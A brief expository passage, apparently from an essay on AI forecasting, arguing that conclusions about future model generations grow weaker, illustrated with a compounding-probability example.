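Conclusions about distant systems are weaker because every generation of models brings new differences. Suppose each generation has a 90 per cent chance of resembling the last in whatever respect a prediction depends on, and the prediction fails as soon as one does not. The prediction then has a 90 per cent chance of holding for the next generation, about 59 per cent after five generations and about 35 per cent after ten.
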